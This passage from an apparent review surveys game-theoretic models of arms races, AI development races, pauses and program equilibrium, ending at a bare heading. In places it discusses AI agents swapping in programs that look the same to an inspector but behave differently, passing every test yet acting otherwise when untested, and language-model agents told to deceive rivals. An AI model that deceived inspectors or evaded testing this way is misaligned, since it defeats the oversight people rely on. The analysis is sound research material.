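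Limited reasoning could interrupt this escalation. The example takes six further steps of reasoning after the 1 per cent who always build, while most people in the guessing game took one or two. A player who stopped after two would expect only a 7 per cent chance of facing an armed rival. But this protection may not last. If players see that 7 per cent of rivals have armed and respond to that, 15 per cent will arm next time, and responding to each new figure will take players through the remaining steps.

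A gap in the range of costs stops the spread more reliably. If 1 per cent of players always build and the other 99 per cent have costs between 5 and 10, a 1 per cent risk is too small to make any of them build. The spread also stops if one player's preferences are common knowledge and its cost is not too low, because the spread depends on both sides being uncertain about each other. One transparent agent may therefore be enough to prevent a race with a secretive one, provided the secretive agent is unlikely to be the kind that always builds.

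### Signals and talk

The political scientist Andrew Kydd (1997) studied a version with such a gap, in which greedy states want war and security seekers want peace. Baliga and Sjöström report that security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. Kydd also considered rivals that meet more than once, where a state's initial level of arming can show whether it is greedy.

Restraint reassures a rival only if a greedy state would lose too much by imitating it. Suppose a security-seeking state loses 1 unit by leaving itself exposed for a year, while a greedy state loses 3 because it also gives up a chance of conquest. Being trusted afterwards is worth 2 units to either. Overall, the security seeker gains 1 unit by holding back and the greedy state loses 1, so a rival that sees a year of restraint can relax. The rival has to see the restraint in time and know roughly how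 much a greedy state would lose by it. An agent with a poor model of its neighbour might dismiss a sincere signal as a trick that involved no sacrifice. A fast crisis may also leave too little time to send such a signal.

Talking is easier, but every player in Baliga and Sjöström's model wants an unarmed rival and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful. An arrangement in which tough players admit to being hawks and the rest say they are doves therefore fails. Baliga and Sjöström found another arrangement that works if players who would always build arms are rare enough. With the costs used above, the players divide as follows.

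| Group | Cost of building | Share of players | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | below 0.72 | 7% | Dove |
| Fairly tough | 0.72 to 1.85 | 11% | Hawk |
| Normal | above 1.85 | 81% | Dove |

If both players call themselves hawks, both hold back, because each knows that the other is not among the very toughest. If one is a hawk and the other a dove, both build. If both are doves, the normal players hold back and the very tough ones build. The fairly tough players call themselves hawks because they care most about making the same choice as their rival, and being a hawk guarantees that. This leaves a gap between the building costs of the very tough and normal players who remain doves, which stops building from spreading. A normal player that hears "dove" faces an 8 per cent risk of an armed rival, which justifies building only if the player's cost of building is below 1.7.

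In this example, both players always arm if they cannot talk, but if they can, both hold back about 68 per cent of the time and both arm about 21 per cent of the time. In the other cases, a very tough player arms while a normal one that trusted it holds back. If the advantage of being ahead is so small that only one player in 10,000 would always arm, both hold back about 96 per cent of the time. But it is still an equilibrium for everyone to ignore the messages and arm, so agents need a shared understanding of what the words mean.

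Baliga and Sjöström give a historical example of each kind of dove. In 1912, Britain was willing to limit its battleships but prepared to build more if Germany would not limit its own, and Germany took a hard line. In 1935, Hitler accepted a treaty limiting the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of the British fleet, but he did not intend to keep it.

The same model could describe decisions to attack rather than to build, but only if striking first brings little advantage. If the advantage is large, *μ* exceeds most players' costs and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which talk achieves nothing. Talk therefore works better against a slow build-up between frightened agents than in a crisis where striking first brings a large advantage.

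### A model of the AI cybersecurity race

A race can also settle when one side really does want to attack. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI. The attacker's investment makes its attacks stronger by a factor *A*, and it also reduces *e*, the protection the defender gets from each unit of its own investment, *D*. Leaving aside the quality of the defender's information, the probability of a breach is

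*q* = *q*₀*A* / (*q*₀*A* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + *eD*)),

where *q*₀ is the probability before either side uses AI. If *q*₀ is 20 per cent and the defender's investment brings *eD* to 4, the risk falls to about 5 per cent. If the attacker then makes its attacks 1.5 times as strong and halves the defender's effectiveness, the risk rises to 11 per cent. More defence can therefore encourage more attack, since the attacker has more to gain from undermining it.

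Bono shows that there is at most one resting point at which both sides invest, provided that √(*A*/*e*) rises more and more slowly as the attacker invests. This holds if the attacker gets diminishing returns from strengthening its attacks and its investment does not wear down the defence too quickly. The second condition is met if the defender's effectiveness falls to a half, a third and a quarter as the attacker adds successive units. If each unit instead halves the defender's remaining effectiveness, there may be several resting points.

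If the race has only one resting point of any kind and neither side's best response is unlimited, the race reaches that point from any start. Each side only has to move gradually towards its best response to the other's current investment, so neither needs to look ahead or guess what the other will do. Big, abrupt adjustments could overshoot. A defender that invests late reaches the same resting point as one that invests early, but suffers more breaches on the way.

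The level at which the race settles depends on how easily the attacker can wear down the defence. If this is difficult, AI attacks stop being profitable once the defender has invested a moderate amount. If it is easy, Bono's model predicts that both sides will keep investing heavily, but at a steady level rather than in a runaway race. An extra unit of attack then changes the risk of a breach more than an extra unit of defence. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, are more pessimistic about the worst attacks on finance, where they expect the attacker's advantage to compound as both sides' AI improves.

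The attacker's advantage also depends on how many systems the defender has to protect. If the defender has to divide a fixed capacity to process warnings among ten separate systems, the attacker's initial advantage per unit of investment is ten times what it would be with one system. If a warning on one system is a tenth as useful on the others, the advantage is about five times as large as with one system. If the warning is fully useful on the others, the number of systems makes no difference.

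Bono's proofs cover one attacker and one defender. He argues informally that many defenders would together spend too much on private defence, because each tries to be a less attractive target than its neighbours, which pushes attackers towards someone else. They would also spend too little on sharing warnings, because most of the benefit goes to others. Defenders could therefore race one another even though none of them wants to attack anybody.

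## Races that put every competitor at risk

Some technologies endanger whoever builds them as well as their rivals, whereas a weapon mainly threatens the other side. An AI that nobody can control could ruin the company that made it along with all its competitors. Companies may still race to build one, because holding back may not reduce the danger at all if a rival carries on and gains the benefits of being first.

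### Cutting corners to finish first

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

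A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team gives up a small amount of safety, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. The cost is an extra risk of *ε* in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the cost balance at

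*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this is more than 1.

With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, two teams take every precaution, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4. A team gains the same benefit from cutting corners in both cases, but the expected harm to it falls as more teams join, because it is less likely to win and its corner-cutting makes only its own victory more dangerous.

The teams usually become more reckless when they know more. With the same values of *e* and *μ*, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

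| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak gives up safety to compensate. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team wins, but how careful it can be depends on its lead over the second-strongest. When teams consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, the most it can choose without falling behind a rival that takes no precautions, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

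Both patterns have exceptions. When *e* and *μ* are both 0.5, the risk for two teams is 67 per cent if all capabilities are public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own. Complete ignorance is still safest, at 50 per cent. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 10, the risk is 1.3 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak.

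Not knowing who is ahead protects these teams. They still know exactly how a rival of any given capability would behave, so they do not have a poor model of the rival in the sense used so far. They also choose only once, so no team can respond to seeing another slow down.

### A race that can stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought he would. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and examines what would make two firms stop without an agreement.

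In their model, each firm's technology advances at a steady speed until the firm stops, after which it can never restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of this per unit of time, called the hazard, depends only on the more advanced technology. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard is zero, and they keep earning from what they have already built.

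To find out how far the race can go, Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm that thinks its rival's technology is frozen at its current level. This is the rosiest view a firm can take of the profits from going on, since a real rival would be advancing too. Even this firm stops once the hazard is at least as large as the rate at which further progress raises its profits. If both firms have technology *t*, the frozen-rival limit is the first point at which

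(1/*π*) × ∂*π*/∂*t*ᵢ ≤ *λ*(*t*),

where *π* is a firm's profit, *t*ᵢ is its own technology and *λ* is the hazard.

For example, suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 per cent a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 25 per cent. The hazard of disaster starts at 10 per cent a year, doubles every year, and reaches the frozen-rival limit of 50 per cent after about 2.3 years. If the firms decided jointly, they would stop after about 1.3 years, when the hazard reached 25 per cent, because that is the rate at which simultaneous progress raises their profits. The chance of disaster before they stop is 19 per cent if they decide jointly and 44 per cent if they race to the limit.

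If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and their rationality is common knowledge, neither goes past the limit. Once both have reached it, going further would earn a firm less than stopping, even if its rival stood still. So if one firm stops, the other faces a rival whose position is fixed, and it stops too. The first firm can foresee this, so it expects safe profits from stopping. In this example, both firms stop exactly at the limit in every equilibrium. With other profit functions they may stop earlier, though the leading firm always goes at least as far as a monopolist would.

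This argument is a form of backward induction, which prevented cooperation in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. It has the opposite effect here because a firm that has stopped cannot cheat later, and the last firm still racing has its own reason to stop. The firms also don't need to be patient, because the limit depends on how the growth of profits compares with the hazard, and both affect all of a firm's future profits in the same proportion, however little it cares about the distant future.

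### When news of a stop comes late

Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, which makes the firms' patience matter. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground to its rival, which is still advancing, and both remain in danger.

Their numerical example uses the same profit rates, a constant hazard of 1 a year and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. With that hazard, a year of racing brings a 63 per cent chance of disaster. The firms are already past the frozen-rival limit, so each would like to stop if the other did. The firms' prospects, in years of current profit, are as follows.

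| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never notices | 0.74 |

The value of stopping first lies between the top and bottom figures, and it depends on how soon the rival is likely to notice. If the average delay is 10 years, stopping first is worth 1.38 years of profit, which is better than racing forever. If the delay is 20 years, it is worth only 1.07. The two options are equal at an average delay of

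(*λ* − *α* + *β*)/(*rα*) = 15 years,

where *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *r* is the discount rate.

If the delay is longer than this, endless racing can be an equilibrium. Each firm keeps racing because the other does, which makes disaster certain, even though each would stop if it learned that the other had. There are also equilibria in which both stop, but nothing guarantees that the firms will reach one.

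Fifteen years is a long delay, and whether the firms can tolerate it depends on how patient they are. If they discount the future at 50 per cent a year, the longest tolerable delay falls to 3 years. Heavy discounting has much the same effect as a short horizon, so this is another case in which late observation and a short horizon make each other worse. Raising the hazard to 2 a year lengthens the tolerable delay to 35 years, because it makes racing forever even less attractive.

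When the delay is shorter than the threshold, both firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium of this example. But each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. The result is a war of attrition, in which both lose by continuing and each hopes the other will stop first. With an average delay of one month, outlasting the rival is worth about half a year of current profit. Each month that both hold out costs them about 0.6 years of profit, so they have little reason to hold out for long.

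Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with fast enough detection, the race overshoots the frozen-rival limit by an amount of the same order as the average delay, though this could still be a large multiple of the delay. If the delay in this example averages one day, their general formula guarantees only that the average overshoot is less than about 15 days. An overshoot of 15 days would carry a 4 per cent chance of disaster.

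### When the rival may never stop

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would respond rationally. Fudenberg and Koh now suppose that each firm may be a type they call "crazy", which never stops, whatever happens. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

Rational firms can end the race in two ways. One can stop first and hope that the other notices and follows, or both can stop at a time they both expect. Stopping together requires less trust when news is slow, but it creates a new temptation to keep racing past the agreed time and stop only after confirming that the rival has stopped. A firm that waits does not fall behind if its rival is the type that never stops.

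There are therefore up to three regions of trust. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to ruin. In the middle region, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. When trust is high, a rational firm would rather stop first than race forever, so a race to ruin between two rational firms cannot be certain. With the numbers above, the regions are as follows.

| Average delay | Low trust | Middle region | High trust |
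|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | below 6.9% | 6.9% to 30% | above 30% |
| 2 years | below 8.7% | 8.7% to 17% | above 17% |
| 1 year | below 11% | none | above 11% |
| 6 months | below 7.9% | none | above 7.9% |
| 1 month | below 5.2% | none | above 5.2% |

Faster detection can make a race harder to stop before it makes it easier. Suppose each firm thinks there is a one in twelve chance that its rival is rational. With a four-year delay in detection, stopping together is worth 1.51 years of profit, while waiting for confirmation is worth 1.42 because disaster will probably strike before the news arrives. The firms can therefore stop together. With a two-year delay, waiting is worth 1.53, so each firm waits and the plan to stop together fails. Neither firm will stop first, because that is worth only 0.95, less than the 1.18 from racing forever. With a six-month delay, stopping first is worth 1.20,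 and endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Some danger remains even when trust is high. The chance that two rational firms race forever is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. With a one-month delay and an even chance that the rival is rational, this upper limit is about 0.3 per cent. But if the rival is the type that never stops, disaster is certain whatever the rational firm does.

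These firms need very little trust to stop first because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. With a hazard of 0.55 a year and a discount rate of 30 per cent, they would need much more. Even if detection were instant, a firm would stop first only if it thought its rival was at least 31 per cent likely to be rational, compared with 4.7 per cent in the original example.

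### More firms and other kinds of danger

The frozen-rival limit holds for any number of firms if they observe one another perfectly. The last firm still racing would stop at the limit. The last two can foresee that, so one of them stops, and the same reasoning extends to larger numbers of firms. Each additional firm adds a step to the reasoning, and every firm has to trust the others to follow it.

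Fudenberg and Koh prove their results on delay and trust only for two firms. Both problems would probably be harder for larger groups. If ten rivals each take an independent time, averaging one month, to notice that a firm has stopped, the last one notices after 2.9 months on average. The hazard depends on the most advanced firm, so a single firm that never stops is enough to ruin everyone, just as one deserter spoiled the stag hunt.

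The limit also depends on whether stopping removes the danger. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh assume the hazard stays at its highest level after everyone stops. In the example where the hazard doubles every year, this assumption shortens the limit from 2.3 years to about 1.4, because each step now permanently increases the danger to the firm. If the hazard is constant, however, stopping no longer makes anyone safer, and the limit disappears.

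### Whether holding back makes anyone safer

In *Racing to Ruin*, a more dangerous technology makes restraint easier. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its "suicide region", competitors rush to deploy a technology even though they expect to lose by doing so, and greater danger widens the gap between when they deploy and when deployment would be best for society.

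Suppose deploying first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20 if there is no disaster, while a disaster means a loss of 1,000 for each competitor. The chance of disaster is 10 per cent whoever deploys first. A competitor's expected payoff is then −10 if it deploys first and −82 if its rival does, so it deploys, although it would get 0 if nobody did. If the chance of disaster rises to 20 per cent, the payoffs fall to −120 and −184, and deploying first is still better. The loss from a disaster doesn't affect which choice is better because the competitor faces the same risk either way.

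In *Racing to Ruin*, the harm from a disaster still affects a firm's choice between stopping and continuing, because one firm's decision to stop can lead the other to stop. The harm would also affect that choice if the disaster struck only the winner, as in the race that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets for language models, because a competitor that held back would avoid the danger whatever its rivals did.

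Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms shifts more of it into speed and makes AGI more likely to be disastrous. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though they expect to be worse off if they reach AGI. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

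In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm has more to spend on safety, but above the critical number of firms they make it more dangerous. If one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its rivals should slow down too.

More competitors do not increase recklessness in every model. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studied players who all face ruin if their activity crosses an unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless. Only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels of activity can be equilibria. The effect of extra competitors therefore depends on how they compete and where the danger comes from.

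### Pausing without giving up

A firm may be more willing to slow down if it can speed up again later. In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to pace the frontier, which means slowing capability development so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms would do this out of self-interest. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time. There is danger only while the leading firm's capability is above a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances.

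Of racing and pacing, only racing can be an equilibrium when the hazard is low. Both are equilibria at intermediate levels of hazard, and only pacing is at high levels. The firms compare the danger with the profits they would give up by pacing. Suppose profits grow 25 per cent a year when all the firms advance at full speed, and safety research advances half as fast as the firms can. Pacing then lowers their profit growth by 12.5 percentage points a year, so pacing together is better than racing together once the hazard from racing is equivalent to a constant 12.5 per cent a year. Whether a firm keeps to the pace also depends on what it could gain by pulling ahead alone.

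In this model, pacing is easier to sustain when firms can quickly observe each other's progress. If they can hide new capabilities until deployment, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the earlier model, firms doubted each other's rationality, and faster detection could do harm by tempting them to wait for proof that a rival had stopped for good. Here they have no such doubts, and a firm that has paused can resume if its rival races ahead. Faster safety research also favours pacing, but when the hazard is low enough, firms may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as they can.

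### Why a state might prefer a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that states could halt work on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, out of self-interest. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race, and a win by a racing state carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Their choices depend crucially on *C*, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely. Armstrong and colleagues in effect set *C* to zero, so a team that thoroughly hates its rivals considers a disaster no worse than losing to one of them.

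A simplified version with two equally capable states shows what a larger *C* does. Suppose the winner takes everything, and a state that pauses still beats a racing rival one time in four. With these numbers, there are three possibilities:

- If *C* is below about 1.2, each state races whatever the other does.
- If *C* is between about 1.2 and 4.7, each state prefers to pause if the other does and to race if the other does, as in a stag hunt.
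- If *C* is above about 4.7, each state pauses even if the other races.

In the last case, a state that pauses gives up some of its chance of winning but makes catastrophe less likely, because its own careful project may still finish first. If it had no chance of beating a racing rival, pausing would not reduce the risk, and the expected harm from catastrophe would again be the same whether it paused or raced. Roussel and colleagues describe a fourth possibility for unequal states, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. They also find that moderate uncertainty about the technology makes pausing attractive in more cases, because neither state can be confident that racing would succeed.

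The argument for a moratorium therefore holds only if governments fear a catastrophe more than they want to win. Roussel and colleagues think this fear is growing, citing opinion polls and a 2023 open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, that called for a six-month pause. This is weak evidence about governments, which may care much more than voters or researchers do about losing a lead over a rival.

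### From firms and states to AI agents

These models describe firms and states. They would apply to AI agents only if the disaster were bad for the agents themselves and the agents cared about what they would lose. One of Fudenberg and Koh's main examples is the loss of human control over AI, which could destroy the firms but might suit an AI agent very well. Agents would share a danger if, for example, one serious accident would lead governments to shut them all down, or if reckless trading could destroy the market they all depended on.

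The agents would need similar views of the danger. Fudenberg and Koh's firms know the hazard exactly, but limited agents would have to estimate it. In the example where the hazard doubles every year, an agent that estimates it at half its true size continues for a year after a better-informed rival has stopped. That extra year raises the cumulative chance of disaster from 44 to 73 per cent. The rival cannot distinguish such an agent from one that will never stop. The same is true of an agent that cannot follow the reasoning that makes stopping worthwhile. A poor model of the rival can therefore reduce trust even when every agent would prefer to stop.

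Stopping is also easier to reverse for an AI agent than for a firm. A company that dismisses its researchers and sells its computers needs years to rebuild, whereas an agent's owner can keep a copy and restart it in minutes. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* therefore fits AI agents better than *Racing to Ruin* does, provided the agents can detect that a rival has resumed before that rival gains a decisive lead.

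The faster the agents move, the sooner each must notice that another has stopped. If the hazard is 1 a year and the second firm takes a month on average to notice that the first has stopped and to stop too, the two firms have a 92 per cent chance of surviving that delay. If agents advanced a hundred times faster and the hazard rose in proportion, their chance of surviving the same delay would be 11 per cent. To match the firms' chance, they would have to cut the average delay to about seven hours.

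## Whether limited agents can inspect one another or bind themselves

An agent that can read its rival's program can check in advance whether the rival will hold back. Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then acts on the player's behalf. If restraint is stable in such a game, agents can keep an agreement without a court or an inspector, which undermines the premise that nothing will make restraint safe.

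Agents that can read each other's programs can show restraint even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where good foresight alone does not produce it. The rival's move then depends on which program an agent submits, so if the agent submits a program that chooses to arm, the rival may arm too.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analysed a program that restrains if the rival's program is an exact copy of itself and arms otherwise. If two agents both submit it in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, the texts match, both programs restrain, and each agent gets 3 points. If one agent switches to a program that always arms, the texts differ, the other program arms too, and the agent that switched gets 1 point. No other switch would get it more than 1 point. Since neither agent can gain by switching programs, Tennenholtz calls the pair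 a program equilibrium.

Comparing two programs of a million characters takes only about a million simple steps, and neither agent has to plan ahead or work out how the other makes decisions.

But one extra space in either text makes both programs arm. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that the same program written in two languages would fail the test. The agents' developers would have to agree on the exact text in advance, which rivals working separately are unlikely to do.

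A looser test is easier to fool. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in a rival's code. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

### Cooperating on proof

A program need not rely on the exact wording of its rival's code if it can prove what the rival will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced agents that try to do this, but they could search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch's FairBot looks only for a proof of at most *k* characters that its rival will restrain. It restrains if it finds one and arms if it does not.

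When two FairBots meet, both restrain, provided *k* is large enough. One would expect both searches to fail, because each FairBot seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none at first gave the right answer for a valid reason.

The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. For two identical FairBots, the reasoning goes like this:

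1. Take the statement "FairBot restrains against FairBot".
2. If a proof of this statement exists within the length limit, each FairBot finds it and restrains, which makes the statement true. This follows directly from FairBot's code, so the system can prove it.
3. Critch's version of Löb's theorem, which covers proofs of limited length, then guarantees that the statement is true once *k* is large enough.
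4. Each FairBot finds its proof and restrains, and both agents get 3 points.

If one agent submits a program that always arms, there is no valid proof that it will restrain, so FairBot arms and that agent gets 1. Critch also proves that two programs written differently and with different length limits will both restrain when they face each other, as long as both act on such proofs and both limits are high enough.

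The theorem does not give a value for that threshold, and the search could be enormous. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 characters. A practical version would need a more efficient search, or a rival that sent the proof with its code, since checking a proof is far easier than finding one.

The outcome also depends on what the program tries to prove. By the same reasoning, two copies of a program that restrains unless it can prove that its rival will arm, given enough room to search, prove that they will arm, and so they do, even though the program sounds friendlier than FairBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that the program also does badly against FairBot. It restrains while FairBot arms, so it gets 0 points and FairBot gets 4. A designer who understood this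 would not submit the program, but designers make mistakes. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) argues that researchers should study how such programs interact whether or not their designers are in equilibrium.

### Cooperating after a simulation

A program could instead run a copy of its rival and do whatever the copy does. Two such programs would never finish, because each simulation would start another. Oesterheld (2018) solves this in *Robust program equilibrium* by giving the program a small probability of cooperating without simulating its rival first.

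Suppose that probability is 10 per cent. Agent A's program randomly draws "simulate", so it runs B's program. The simulated B also draws "simulate" and runs A's program inside the simulation. This inner copy of A draws "restrain". The simulated B copies it, and the real A copies the simulated B. The real B runs its own chain of simulations, which also ends in restraint, so both agents get 3 points.

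A chain takes nine simulations on average, though about one in a hundred takes 44 or more. Shorter chains leave a program more exposed to rivals that arm. A rival that always arms gets 1.3 points on average, because the simulating program restrains outright one time in ten, and the simulating program gets 0.9. The rival would still do better to restrain and get 3. Lowering the chance of outright restraint to 1 per cent nearly removes this exposure but raises the average chain to 99 simulations.

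With larger groups, the method may never finish. If each of three programs simulates both of the others 90 per cent of the time, every simulation starts 1.8 more on average, so the tenth level contains about 357 simulations. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list determines how deep the simulations go, and each new simulation begins further along it, so the process has to end.

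Simulation can still require a lot of computation. With three agents and a depth of nine, running every simulation separately takes about 262,000 runs, although storing and reusing the results would cut this to 27. Agents without a shared list can still cooperate in many games, but Cooper and colleagues prove that these agents cannot use simulation to sustain every agreement that exact copies can.

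### What language models do with each other's code

Language models can both write and read these programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, collected 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked 12 models to predict from the code whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a rival that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. The models did worse on programs that made random choices. Newer models may well be more accurate.

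Whether 88 per cent accuracy is enough to justify restraint depends on how common peaceful programs are. Suppose an agent is right 88 per cent of the time about both peaceful and hostile programs. If half of all rivals are peaceful, a rival it judges peaceful has an 88 per cent chance of being so, well above the two-thirds that restraint requires in the stag hunt. If only one rival in ten is peaceful, that chance drops to 45 per cent, and the agent should arm even against rivals it judges peaceful.

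Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. The programs played ten contests of ten rounds each and could read each other's code. Between contests, each agent saw its rival's program and wrote a new one of its own. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped.

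The deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. Programs read their rival's code most in the first contest and much less after that, as the agents came to rely on what they had seen of the rival between contests. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variations on tit-for-tat. When the researchers modelled a population in which higher-scoring types multiply, the population could become either all cooperative or all deceptive. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, those that simply maximised their payoff took over.

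This is weak evidence that readable code produces cooperation. The agents mostly ended up relying on tit-for-tat, which can work over ten rounds without reading any code.

Readable code is also useful to an agent that wants to beat its rival. *RevengeBench* (2026) pits five language models against 20 opponents in four programming games and tests how much having an opponent's strategy code helps a model. Oesterheld told Filan that trading firms usually hide how their programs work because one trader's gain is another's loss. Agents have a reason to reveal their code only if they can gain by cooperating, as in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

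### Whether a rival can read the code and believe it

Most capable AI agents run on trained neural networks, and Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about the output of a large network may be impossible. An agent could avoid this problem by simulating its rival, since running a network doesn't require proving anything about it. But the agent would need a full copy of the rival's network, which few developers would give a competitor. It would also need enough computing power to run that network many times, so a small agent could not simulate a much larger one.

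An agent built on an unreadable network could write a short, readable program and let it decide, as Kimi K2 did in the experiments. Its rival would have to be sure that the program actually controlled the agent's actions. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both agents can always swap in a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the other side, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both arm. Testing an agent's behaviour leaves a similar gap, because the agent can pass every test and still arm in a situation that the tester did not try.

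Imperfect inspection can still deter cheating. Suppose an agent has promised to run Tennenholtz's program but secretly runs one that always arms, and its rival notices the swap with probability *d*. The cheat gets 1 point if the rival notices and 4 if it does not, or 4 − 3*d* on average. Keeping the promise gets 3 points, so cheating scores worse on average if the rival catches more than one swap in three. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, programs could sustain more cooperation when they were shown more about one another.

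Programs might also help with private information, one of Fearon's explanations for war. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends program equilibrium to players with private information, using programs that disclose it only under certain conditions. An agent could reveal a hidden strength only to a rival whose program would respond by settling, which Japan could not do before its war with Russia in 1904.

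### Too many possible agreements

Agents that can read and trust each other's programs still have to choose which agreement to make. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any feasible result that gives each player at least as much as it could get if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1 point.

A and B could agree that A restrains every time while B restrains only 60 per cent of the time. A then gets 1.8 points on average and B gets 3.4. A would prefer a better deal, but if B's program arms against anyone who refuses this one, A does best to accept. B could demand even better terms, restraining only slightly more than a third of the time, and A would still get more than 1 point. If A's program restrains only on equal terms and B's restrains only on the terms B chose, the programs do not match and both arm.

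Each agent would therefore like to fix its terms first and leave the other to adapt.

### The race to commit first

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) concerns agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent does not care whether a rival created its present options maliciously, so it gives in to a threat whenever it expects resisting to turn out worse. Its rivals therefore have a reason to make threats that they cannot withdraw, and to do so before it makes threats of its own. Kokotajlo argues that commitments made too soon can sometimes end in disaster. He presented these claims as tentative, but in 2020 he added that he considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

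For example, two agents must divide 100 units of computing capacity. Each can either commit to demanding 80 units or wait. If one commits and the other waits, the one that waits accepts 20. If both wait, they split the capacity equally, and if both commit, they fight and get nothing. Committing is the better choice when the other agent is less than 60 per cent likely to commit. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each commits 60 per cent of the time, and they fight in 36 per cent of cases. Each gets 32 units on average, compared with 50 if both waited.

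Limited computing strengthens the temptation to commit early. An agent may need an hour to work out a sensible demand but only a second to make a rash one. If it spends that hour studying its rival, it may find that the rival has already committed, and then its best choice is to give in. Ignorance is an advantage here, so the agent has a reason to bind itself before thinking the matter through.

The fights happen because each agent observes the other too late, and so commits without knowing that the other already has. Faster observation would prevent many of these fights, but the quicker agent would still get 80 units and the slower one 20. Each would then have a reason to spend heavily on becoming faster than the other.

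### Replies to the problem

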